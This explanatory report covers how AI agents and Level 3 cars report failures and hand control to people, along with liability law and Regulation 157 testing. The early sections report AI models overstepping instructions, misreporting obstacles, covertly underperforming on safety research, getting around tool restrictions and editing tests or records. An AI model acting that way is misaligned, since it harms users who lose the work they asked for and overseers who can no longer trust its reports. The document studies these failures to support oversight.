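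The failed tool and the missing access were obvious obstacles that would have been easy to report. Teaching a model to ask for help is less likely to prevent a third kind of mistake, in which the model doesn't detect a problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

An AI agent's failure may go unnoticed for a long time. On 18 July, while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks it was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent.

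Anthropic picked these incidents out of its records, so they don't show how often Claude works around an obstacle. The behavior may stem from training. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, some training environments rewarded models for getting around tool restrictions, and the company is removing or repairing those environments. A model rewarded only for finishing a task gets no reward for stopping to report a broken tool.

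Training a model to be persistent is useful, though, because an agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI ran into this conflict with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks, but it could carry on without asking for permission, even with outside tools that might be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. OpenAI cancelled the release, and its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the right balance is difficult to find.

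### Obstacles missing from the report

OpenAI released the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, on 17 November 2026. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the system card, OpenAI's safety documentation for the models. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

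OpenAI blamed confusion for nearly all the unreported faults in its confession tests, but confusion can't explain why a model leaves out an obstacle it had identified. Brevity may be one cause. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's guide for developers describes the model as more concise than earlier ones and advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise" written for those models. The guide doesn't connect this with unreported obstacles, but a model trained or instructed to be brief could easily drop a sentence about a missing file.

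OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety research tasks, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself, according to a passage quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and 16% under the capability description.

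IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, describes a researcher whose project stalled for days over an obstacle that Astra had invented. The researcher had no quick way to check this false alarm, so the delay lasted until they switched to a different model. In another case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary.

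OpenAI also searched its records of employees' everyday use. In 0.25% of safety-related tasks, Astra's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to help less without telling the user, compared with 0.11% of capabilities tasks. The true share is probably higher, because the reasoning in most of the sessions that first caught the researchers' attention contained no obvious decision of this kind. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious about research it found ethically doubtful, and the company found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety work. Astra could have stated its objection openly, so that the researcher could answer it or give the task to someone else.

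### Which actions need a pause

The threshold rule for alarms also applies to an agent's questions. Suppose a question costs the wholesaler €1 in time and distraction. If a wrong price in a draft costs a further €4 to correct, the agent should ask when the probability of an error is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If a wrong email to every customer costs €199, it should ask above 0.5%. An agent can rarely be 99.5% certain about an instruction somebody wrote in a hurry, so it should always ask before it sends the email.

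OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 follows similar reasoning. Its suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable assumptions that the user can reverse, state them and keep working. They also tell it to stop when it is blocked, when the scope of the task changes substantially or when the user has to make a decision, and to check before any irreversible or destructive action.

Claude Code's standard settings are stricter. It needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started, according to the *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT. A user who has to approve hundreds of harmless edits may stop reading them, for the same reasons people ignore alarms that are mostly false. Anthropic opposes laws that would require human approval for every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.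 Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in less friction, but its data on how experienced users behave support the argument. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to step in, but not that they approve every action.

Approving only the irreversible actions takes far less of the user's time. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and other developers are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would need 8 approvals per 1,000 actions. At 10 seconds each, these would take the user 80 seconds, compared with almost three hours to approve all 1,000. The estimate relies on classifications by Claude, which could not always distinguish real actions from tests. The share will also be much higher for an agent that mainly sends emails or places orders.

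Building these pauses into the tools is safer than relying on an instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to stop before submitting the form. If the software that submits forms had required a person's approval, the model's wrong prediction about the next page would not have mattered. The wholesaler could likewise give the agent an email account that can save drafts but not send them. This works for actions that somebody can list in advance, such as paying, deleting, publishing and sending. The agent still has to recognise for itself when a request is ambiguous or when it is guessing.

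### Leaving work that a person can resume

A pause helps only if the person can continue from where the agent stopped. Suppose the price update fails after 2,600 of the 4,000 prices. If the agent has been overwriting the live list, customers see a mixture of old and new prices, and nobody can easily tell which are which. If it has been working on a copy and recording each change, customers still see the old list and a person can resume at row 2,601. Similarly, pilots trim the rudder before they disconnect an autopilot so that the aircraft is stable when they take over.

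The person also needs to understand where the work stands. OpenAI's guide warns that after a long task, the model's final answer may use abbreviations and jargon from its own reasoning or from other agents. It recommends asking for a report that makes sense to someone who hasn't followed the progress updates. For the wholesaler, a useful report would state which rows are finished, which exchange rate the agent used and its source, what error stopped the work, and what the wholesaler now has to decide. A report that said only "The update is mostly complete" would leave the wholesaler to find all of this out.

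An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. The guide describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question and continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent could ask about the exchange rate and meanwhile match product codes. If it misjudges what depends on the answer, the person may return to find an hour of work that has to be redone. Keeping the work done in the meantime separate until the answer arrives limits the damage.

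### Checking a report against records

The recipient of an agent's report can check much of it against records the agent did not write. Osmani, a software engineer, recommends in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that agents supply evidence with their work, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps to reproduce a result. The table applies this idea to the kinds of statement an agent might make.

| Statement in the report | What to check it against | What the check can miss |
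|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | The log of the test run and the list of changed files | Faults that no test covers |
| The supplier's file was missing | The full log of the agent's actions | A file that another program removed and later restored |
| The email is still a draft | The mail server's log | A message sent through another service |
| The exchange rate came from the central bank | The bank's published rate for that day | Whether the supplier meant that day's rate |
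| The work follows the instructions | The instructions, read by a person | An instruction that both the person and the agent misunderstood |

The person should check for changed files as well as passing tests, because an agent can make a test pass by editing it. For the missing file, the person needs the full log, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes reported obstacles it had caused itself. The last step's error message would confirm that the file was missing but not that the agent had deleted it ten steps earlier.

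The agent must not be able to edit the records used to check its reports. Case studies from Anthropic include agents that altered records and hid a change to a program's code. A log that the agent writes itself is not an independent check on its report.

Records show what an agent did but seldom show why. Anthropic cautions that a model's own explanations are not enough to reliably establish its motives, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). The wholesaler can correct a price without knowing the motive, but a developer trying to prevent the next failure needs to know it. Haiku's log would show the same submitted form whether the model had expected another page or had ignored its instructions, and the two faults need different fixes.

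A confession can direct a reviewer to the one doubtful exchange rate among thousands of logged actions, and the reviewer can then use the log to confirm or refute the confession. Confessions can't show how often faults go unreported, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of reports that mention no fault. If 6 of 200 such reports contained faulty work, the wholesaler would know that roughly 3% of apparently clean reports have a problem.

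## Who is liable before and after a takeover request

A machine's records of what it did and when also matter to courts after a crash. Suppose a Level 3 car issues a takeover request on a motorway and hits a stationary van three seconds later. The driver had been reading, which the law allowed, and was reaching for the wheel while the car was still steering. The van's occupants want compensation, and the police want to know whether the driver committed an offence.

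Suppose instead that the driver hears the request but goes on reading, and the car hits the van after 15 seconds. Or suppose the system fails without issuing a request, and the car weaves across its lane markings for half a minute before the crash, so that anyone who looked up would have known something was wrong. German, British, Chinese and American law treat these cases quite differently.

### Germany

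Germany's Road Traffic Act has had rules for automated cars since 2017. Section 1a, in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, requires the car to be able to warn the driver "with sufficient time in reserve" before it gives up control. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over at any time. The driver must take over without delay if the system requests it, or if the driver recognises, or must recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold.

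Neither "sufficient time" nor "without delay" is defined numerically. A document of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, explains "without delay" as reacting without culpable hesitation, which depends on the individual case. The German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft law did not define a timely request. An amendment that the Bundestag passed in March 2026 renames these systems from "highly or fully automated" to "automated" but does not change the driver's duties.

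The injured people do not have to wait for a court to settle any of this. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the car's owner is liable for the damage whether or not anyone was at fault. A technical defect does not normally excuse the owner. The van's occupants can claim directly from the owner's insurer, and the limit for injuries caused by automated driving is €10 million, twice the usual amount.

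The driver is also liable unless they can prove that they took proper care. A driver who crashed three seconds after the takeover request should be able to prove this, since three seconds is close to the average takeover time in the experiments Zhang and colleagues collected. The car has to record when the system was in use and when it requested a takeover, which gives the driver some evidence. A driver who kept reading for 15 seconds after the request does not have this defence.

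German law requires the most of drivers when the system fails without warning. Half a minute of weaving is probably an obvious circumstance, even to someone reading a book, so the driver may be at fault despite receiving no warning. The case is harder when a car smoothly follows the wrong lane markings through roadworks, because the law lets the driver look away and it's unclear how much a driver who is looking away must notice.

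If the car was defective, the insurer can try to recover its payout from the manufacturer. According to the parliament's research service, such claims often fail because the systems are complex and claimants have limited access to the data. A new EU product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof for injured people when technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

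### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer about the driver's liability, at least in criminal law. Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while an authorised system is driving, and is not guilty of offences that arise from the way the car drives. PACTS (2024), a British road safety group, explains that a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the vehicle in automated mode.

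This immunity continues after a takeover request until the "transition period" ends. If the period is 10 seconds, for example, the driver in the three-second crash is still immune, but the one who read on for 15 seconds isn't. The second driver keeps the immunity only if the crash results from the car breaching a particular requirement of its authorisation.

The immunity doesn't cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can't rely on it. It also doesn't cover a user who has deliberately tampered with the car so that the system works outside its authorised conditions.

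If the system fails without requesting a takeover, the British driver is better off than the German one. The transition period never starts, so the British driver's immunity continues, however obviously the car is weaving. The Act makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in a dangerous state, but only if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user when they switched the system on. A driver who activates the system with the front bumper hanging off could be guilty, but one whose bumper falls off ten minutes later could not, at least under this provision. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the dangerous state causes a death.

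Under the British rule, a person who notices a fault has no specific duty to act. This removes a possible safeguard, but the loss seems small because people who see their own car weaving have a strong reason to grab the wheel anyway. The German rule does impose a duty, but it leaves drivers who are reading unsure how often to look up.

A driver who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out. Most of the evidence for both will be in the car. If the driver argues instead that the car breached its authorisation requirement, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

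None of this helped drivers immediately. According to the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), section 46, which defines the user-in-charge, was not in force at royal assent. In 2025 the government said it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### China and the United States

China is considering a more direct rule in a draft traffic law, which would make the carmaker liable for violations and crashes while a Level 3 system is active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*). The carmaker would then be liable for the silent failure. The other two cases depend on when the system stops counting as active. If it counts as active until the driver takes the wheel, the carmaker could be liable even when the driver ignores a request. If it stops being active at the request, the driver could be liable for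 a crash one second later.

American drivers have the least certainty about their liability. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman argue in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) that a court may hold the operator criminally liable even while a Level 3 system is driving. A manufacturer's statement that the driver may watch a film doesn't bind the court. No American state had adopted the 10-second period in UN Regulation 157, so it was unclear whether a driver would be liable for a crash straight after a takeover request.

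Widen and Koopman point to two prosecutions. The operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to a felony, and a Tesla owner in California pleaded no contest after a fatal crash on Autopilot. Both drivers had a duty to supervise the car throughout, so the cases are weak precedents for a Level 3 driver who was allowed to look away. Still, in both cases prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat even though a computer was steering.

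State law also varies. Florida's traffic code, for instance, treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator. This helps establish who broke a traffic rule, but it doesn't settle how a jury should divide the damages.

| Legal system | Crash 3 seconds after a request | Driver ignores the request for 15 seconds | Silent but obvious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (compensation) | Owner's insurer pays; driver can probably prove due care | Owner's insurer pays; driver also at fault | Owner's insurer pays; driver at fault if they should have noticed |
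| Britain (criminal law, assuming a 10-second transition period) | Driver immune | Driver liable, unless the car breached the relevant requirement | Driver immune, unless the danger was obvious at activation |
| China (draft) | Carmaker liable if the system still counts as active | Depends on when the system stops being active | Carmaker liable |
| US states | Court decides, with no common grace period | Driver likely to bear some blame | Court decides how much the driver should have noticed |

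### The proposed grace period

Widen and Koopman want state legislatures to settle who is liable before the courts do. Their proposal treats the automated system as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, explains that the computer is compared with a reasonable driver rather than an average one, and that the manufacturer is responsible if the computer fails to meet that standard.

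The computer driver has this duty whenever it is steering. It can return the duty to the person by requesting a takeover, or after the person ignores warnings from the driver monitoring system. In either case, the person has a "10-second safe harbor" to regain control before the duty passes back, as Koopman puts it in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*.

The draft statute frames this as contributory negligence, which is fault by an injured person that reduces or removes their right to compensation. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) specifies a part of the takeover period in which the human driver cannot, as a matter of law, be contributorily negligent.

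Suppose the driver in the three-second crash has injuries worth $100,000, and a jury thinks the driver was 40% to blame for not braking sooner. In most American states the driver would recover at most $60,000 from the manufacturer. In the few states that keep the traditional rule, a driver with any share of the fault could recover nothing. Under the proposal the jury couldn't consider the slow response, and a manufacturer whose computer had driven negligently would owe the full $100,000.

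One reason for a fixed period is that people need time to take over, and a jury that knows how the crash ended may underestimate how much. Another is the cost of proving a claim. If a car runs a red light, a negligence claim depends on whether a reasonable driver would have done so. A product liability claim usually requires the injured person to show what was wrong with the product, which for software means hiring expensive experts. Koopman would keep product liability for its more usual role.

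Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, add that results under existing law could vary by state. They also worry that the complicated interaction between person and machine could limit liability too broadly, leaving injured people without compensation for driving that would be considered negligent if a human did it. A manufacturer could argue in almost any Level 3 crash that the driver should have done something, but the grace period rules out that argument for the seconds when it is least fair.

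Ten seconds may be too short, though. Widen and Koopman themselves ask whether a car could put its driver in a situation that no reasonable person could recover from in that time. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts the response time for complex situations in the tens of seconds, and the drivers in Merat and colleagues' simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. This is a reason to treat ten seconds as a minimum, after which a court should still ask whether the particular driver had a fair chance in the traffic at the time.

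It could also be too generous. A driver who looks up after two seconds, sees the van and does nothing would escape blame for the next eight. Few people would let a crash happen to preserve a legal claim, but some might assume that the car will cope. Koopman's summary of the proposal includes a duty to intervene when a person would reasonably know to do so. If that duty applied during the ten seconds, this driver would be liable, but there would again be some argument about what the driver ought to have noticed.

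If the protection ended as soon as the driver touched the wheel, someone who took over early, after two seconds, and swerved badly would be worse off than someone who waited. The British Act deals with this better by keeping the immunity for the results of what the car did before the handover, unless the person's own driving afterwards also contributed by falling below that of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Those circumstances presumably include having had two seconds to understand the scene.

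Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, favour identifying a single responsible party in advance, which would spare the injured person any dispute over when the takeover request was made. German owners' liability already spares the people in the van much of that dispute, but it helps the driver less, because the driver still needs to know whether they may read while the system is driving.

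### The moral crumple zone

Widen and Koopman want to prevent what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish termed a "moral crumple zone." Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator of a complex automated system absorbs the moral and legal blame when the whole system malfunctions, despite having little control over it. One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, whose pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected.

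The three-second crash fits the description well. The manufacturer chose the sensors, wrote the software and decided when the car would issue its request. The driver had only the last three seconds to respond. Blaming the driver would also do little for safety, because the next driver would react no faster. The manufacturer, however, could have fitted a second radar.

But a driver who reads on through 15 seconds of alarms had a clear signal, probably enough time, and a simple thing to do, so that driver is not in a crumple zone. If users had no duty at all, some would sleep through requests or defeat the driver monitoring, and more cars would stop in live motorway lanes. That risk is the reason for the British government's proposed duty to respond. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023) objects to blaming drivers for crashes that technology faults initiate, but it doesn't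 argue that drivers are never to blame.

A driver's duty should depend on what they could have done. It is reasonable to require a driver to stay awake, not tamper with the driver-monitoring system, and respond to an unmistakable alarm. It is unreasonable to require the same driver to notice that the car has misread a lane marking while they are reading a book, because that makes them liable for supervising the car when they aren't watching the road.

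### Tesla's late disengagements

When a system switches off just before a crash, the timing can give a misleading picture of who was driving. In June 2022 the American road safety agency, NHTSA, published an analysis of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

No driver could be expected to take over usefully in that time. Even the fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' collection would have had at most a few tenths of a second left to brake. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017), an American think tank, had compared such a handover to passing a hot potato. The finding also shows that control at the moment of impact is a bad legal test, because by that test the human was driving in a typical crash in this group of crashes.

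The finding doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would get the blame, although many people took it that way. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver was responsible for supervising it both before and after the disengagement, and switching off would have given Tesla little legal advantage. A system may also disengage because it has finally detected that it can't cope, or because the driver or the emergency brakes have intervened, and an average isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

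NHTSA also found that, where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for about 8 seconds on average, so an attentive driver could have avoided many of the crashes. Autopilot had the same 8 seconds, which suggests that it had been failing without warning the driver well before it disengaged at the last second.

Manufacturers of Level 3 cars would have an incentive to have the system disengage just before a crash, because liability can pass to the human along with control. The British Act removes most of this incentive by making the user's immunity depend on what caused the crash. If a car steers towards a parked fire engine and disengages half a second before impact, its user is still immune. Widen and Koopman's ten seconds would have a similar effect. Regulators can also collect data from before the disengagement. Koopman told Congress that manufacturers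 should have to gather this data whenever the computer driver was active in the 30 seconds before a crash.

### Why carmakers are leaving Level 3

Clear liability rules protect the driver by moving the cost to someone else, often the manufacturer. In 2026 the two German carmakers with approved Level 3 systems withdrew them. Mercedes-Benz announced in January that the new S-Class would not have a Level 3 system for now, and BMW dropped its system from the revised 7 Series.

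Both systems had been expensive for what they did. The parliament's research service puts the price at about €6,000 as an optional extra. BMW's system worked at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz's worked at up to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand motorway lane behind another vehicle. A commuter who used such a system for 50 hours a year over five years would pay €24 for each hour of reading. Nobody has published how many buyers thought this worthwhile.

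The research service cites press reports that BMW blamed a mismatch between cost and demand, and that Mercedes-Benz had similar reasons. S&P Global puts more weight on liability, which it says is why Level 2 and Level 3 have developed so differently. It also reports that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of cost, difficult validation and limited consumer interest.

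These explanations are hard to separate. A manufacturer that is liable while its system drives has to pay for extra sensors, computers and testing, as well as for any remaining crashes, and it passes these costs on to buyers. But liability can't be the whole explanation, since Germany settled much of its law in 2017 and the systems still sold poorly there. According to the studies and companies that the research service reviewed, the largest obstacle was the lack of internationally harmonised rules. S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany as examples of countries that have brought the UN's Level 3 rules into national law, so manufacturers have a small market over which to spread their costs.

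BMW, like Mercedes-Benz, is now concentrating on advanced Level 2 systems. BMW's new system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h and confirm a lane change by looking at the mirror. It costs a fraction of what a Level 3 system does. S&P Global expects advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 until 2030, although cheaper sensors and better software should make later Level 3 cars more viable.

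The new system works at more than twice the speed of BMW's old one and on far more roads. But the driver has to watch the road throughout and gets no grace period, so in the three-second crash, this driver would have been at fault for opening the book.

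## Testing whether the requirement is met

Before a car goes on sale, an assessor has to judge whether it will detect its own failures, report them and hand control back to the driver in time. The usual order is to analyse how the system could fail, inject faults in simulation and in real hardware, test the car on a track, try the handover with ordinary users, and then monitor the cars in service.

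### Analysing what could fail

Annex 4 of the United Nations regulation on lane keeping systems, Regulation 157, requires the manufacturer to analyse both the effects of a part failing and the possible causes of each hazard. In the first analysis, engineers ask what happens if, for example, the radar stops working, freezes on its last reading or reports half the true distance. In the second, they take a hazard, such as hitting a stationary queue, and look for everything that could cause it, which might include a failed radar, a lorry that the system misidentifies or a sleeping driver. The manufacturer must also document which warning the car gives for each failure condition, and to whom.

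The analysis also has to cover errors that occur when no part has failed. Under Regulation 157, a single perception malfunction without a failure should not lead to a hazardous event, and the manufacturer has to explain how the design prevents this.

The analysis passes if every failure on the list has a safe response and the argument holds up when the approval authority spot-checks hazards. It can't show that the car behaves as the documents describe or that the list is complete.

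### Injecting faults

In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and watch how the system responds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes each injected fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it is expected to cause. For the car in the opening example, a tester might make the radar overstate distances by 30% for 20 seconds, starting when the queue is 480 metres ahead. The expected hazard is a collision with the queue.

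The framework's simulated faults are wrong high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. Testers activate them close to places where a wrong choice is hard to undo, because the same fault on an empty road might do no harm. This tests whether the monitor detects the problem while the vehicle can still recover. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies fault injection to perception errors, whichever component produces them.

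The test should mix trials with and without a fault in random order. Otherwise, a monitor that raises an alarm every time would get a perfect score. The system passes if the monitor detects the fault within its allotted time, the car responds as documented, and the false-alarm rate stays below its limit.

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but a simulated radar fails only in the ways its programmers thought of. Regulation 157 allows simulation for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but not as a substitute for the physical tests. A June proposal for the 2026 UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

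In a hardware test, the tester feeds a false signal into a real unit. Under Regulation 157, the approval authority must do this for at least one unit and must not test several simultaneous failures. It can cut a power supply that two radars share, because the supply is one unit. But it can't test the second radar failing after the first has failed, so the analysis has to cover that case.

Driving systems built as a single AI model will be harder to test this way, because they may have no separate perception output for a tester to alter. A Japanese paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists poor reproducibility and difficult root-cause analysis among the concerns about such systems.

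Fault injection also suits AI agents. A tester could remove the supplier's spreadsheet or revoke a permission in some of the wholesaler's tasks, then count how often the agent reports the obstacle.

### The track tests in Annex 5

Annex 5 of Regulation 157 sets a minimum programme of track tests, which the technical service performs or witnesses. The approval authority chooses the speeds, targets and road curves, so the manufacturer can't tune the car to one known test. The pass criteria come directly from the regulation's requirements.

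To test the takeover request, examiners may induce faults or bring the car to the edge of its operating conditions. For the dead radar, they could disconnect the sensor at speed while the driver does nothing. The car passes if it requests a takeover when it detects the failure, and then strengthens the warning, waits and stops within the regulation's time limits. Other checks cover planned and unplanned events, an unbuckled or absent driver, and the ways a driver can take back control.

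Several tests concern what the car must do without the driver:

- The vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, and the test car has to avoid it.
- Motorcycle and pedestrian targets stand at the edges of the neighbouring lanes, to check that the sensors reach as far as the manufacturer declared.
- A manhole lid or small branch lies in the lane, and the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for it.
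- Another vehicle cuts in so closely that a collision is unavoidable. The manufacturer has to show, by a test or by documents, that the car doesn't unreasonably change its control strategy, for instance by switching itself off.

The branch test checks for needless emergency braking, but Annex 5 has no similar test for needless takeover requests. A car could pass every track test and still make a needless takeover request every day.

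Once the car has passed the track test, it is tested on the road, but only with the system free of faults. The route must bring the car close to the limits of its operating conditions. Roadworks, toll stations and approaching emergency vehicles are only recommended scenarios, although events of this kind produce real takeover requests.

### Trying the handover with ordinary users

A professional test driver who knows that the radar is about to fail can't show how an owner would react. Regulation 157 mentions tests with end users as one possible form of validation but doesn't require them.

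*Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) provides yes-or-no questions for simulated handovers. They include whether the system issues a takeover request when the driver ignores its warnings, and whether it moves to reduced operation and a safe stop if nobody responds. Two more are whether the driver takes over within the specified time and whether the driver then copes with the situation. The drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment took over quickly but then drove roughly, so coping needs its own criterion, such as staying in the lane and avoiding harsh braking.

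Each participant should face an unexpected takeover request only once, because people take over faster with practice. Even then, a session of an hour or so can't reproduce the effect of months of uneventful driving.

The guidance to the 2026 UN rules leaves the amount of testing largely to the manufacturer. In the European Commission's proposed explanation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, "sufficient" refers to the scope of the tests on the fallback response. The manufacturer is encouraged to explain why it chose its test scenarios and how it decided how many to run, which depends on the vehicle's use and operating conditions.

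A related proposal, also in GlobalAutoRegs, would judge test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, and it notes that none of these is robust alone. A manufacturer that ran 500 handover tests, all on dry motorways at noon, would have many trials but poor coverage. The guidance on variety is sensible, but without sample-size statistics an assessor has no basis for saying that 20 people are too few.

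### How many trials are enough

Suppose a monitor misses a share *m* of faults. The chance that it detects all of *n* independent injected faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *m*, this chance has to be 5% or less:

*(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3 / m*

For a miss rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 trials without a miss. Allowing one miss raises the total to 473 trials, and the tester should decide before starting whether to allow it.

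| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 47 million |

To reliably get through 299 trials without a miss, a monitor has to miss far fewer faults than the 1% target allows. One that misses 1 fault in 200 meets the target but has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 still fails about a quarter of the time.

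The same formula applies to people. If 30 drivers all take over safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. If an approval authority injects a fault into one unit once and the system passes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 95%. The approval test is therefore a spot check on the manufacturer's documents and by itself provides almost no evidence of reliability.

Running thirty million trials at one a minute, day and night, would take 57 years. A thousand computers that each simulate a trial in 10 seconds could finish in three and a half days, but the result would depend on how accurately the simulator models very rare events, and nobody has seen those events often enough to check the model.

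### Why rare failures need analysis and redundancy

Engineers can avoid most of those trials by dividing the claim into parts. If the component in the earlier diagnostic coverage example is a radar that fails once in 100,000 hours, and its monitor misses 1% of those failures, one failure goes undetected every 10 million hours. Testing the monitor's part of this claim takes 299 trials. Testing the radar's part takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. A thousand radars on test benches could accumulate those hours in 300 hours each, although such a short test would not show the effects of wear.

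Testers can also split the claim when a system has redundant parts. If each of two steering computers fails to respond once in 3,200 demands, and they fail independently, both fail together about once in 10 million demands. Showing this takes about 9,600 failure-free trials of each computer, instead of 30 million of the pair. But these trials can't show that the computers fail independently, which takes an analysis of their power supplies, software and wiring.

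Trials on known faults also overstate diagnostic coverage. Suppose the manufacturer's list includes 95% of the faults that will occur on the road, and the monitor catches all of those but only half of the rest. The monitor will pass 299 trials drawn from the list, but it will miss 2.5% of faults on the road (5% × 0.5). Repeating the same trial makes the overstatement worse, because cutting the same cable 299 times tests only one fault.

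One remedy is for someone outside the development team to choose some of the faults, for example from repair records, and keep them secret until the test. Failures that occur in service can then be compared with the fault list. If 6 of the first 60 were not on it, the list probably misses at least a tenth of what goes wrong, since some unlisted failures will not have been detected.

### What the recorder stores

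Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs interactions between the system and the driver. It must store each takeover request with its cause, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. It must also store how the driver switched the system off, the start of any minimum risk manoeuvre, emergency manoeuvres, severe failures and detected collisions. Each entry includes a date, a time and the software version. The data must survive a crash of specified severity and a loss of power, and the recorder must resist tampering.

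The times are accurate only to within a second, so if the two errors are independent, a recorded gap of 3 seconds between a request and a crash could be anywhere from 1 to 5 seconds. Both times come from the same clock, so the error will usually be smaller, but it could still matter to the driver in the three-second crash.

When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A footnote in the regulation suggests a capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. A pattern of false alarms over two years would be lost unless the manufacturer collected the data before it was overwritten.

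The 2026 UN rules also require images, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible working group agreed that these must run from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. The images could help show, for example, whether a lorry was in view when the car failed to react. But if a car crashes 10 seconds after its takeover request, the images start 3 seconds after the request, too late to show what prompted it.

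A failure that the system does not report has no entry of its own in the log kept under Regulation 157, so an investigator has to infer it from the surrounding entries and other evidence.

| Problem | Pattern in the record | Evidence needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | A collision, or a sudden steering override by the driver, with no earlier takeover request | Images or sensor data that show an error; an inspection that finds a broken part |
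| Late request | A request followed within a few seconds by an emergency manoeuvre or collision | Sensor data that show when the fault or hazard first became detectable |
| False alarm | A request for a system failure, then an ordinary takeover | An inspection that finds no fault; a replay in which the system copes |
| No response by the driver | A request, then a minimum risk manoeuvre at least 10 seconds later | Data from the driver camera, if the car keeps them |

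None of these patterns is proof, because a driver may override the steering just because they want to drive, and an intermittent fault may disappear before the car reaches a workshop.

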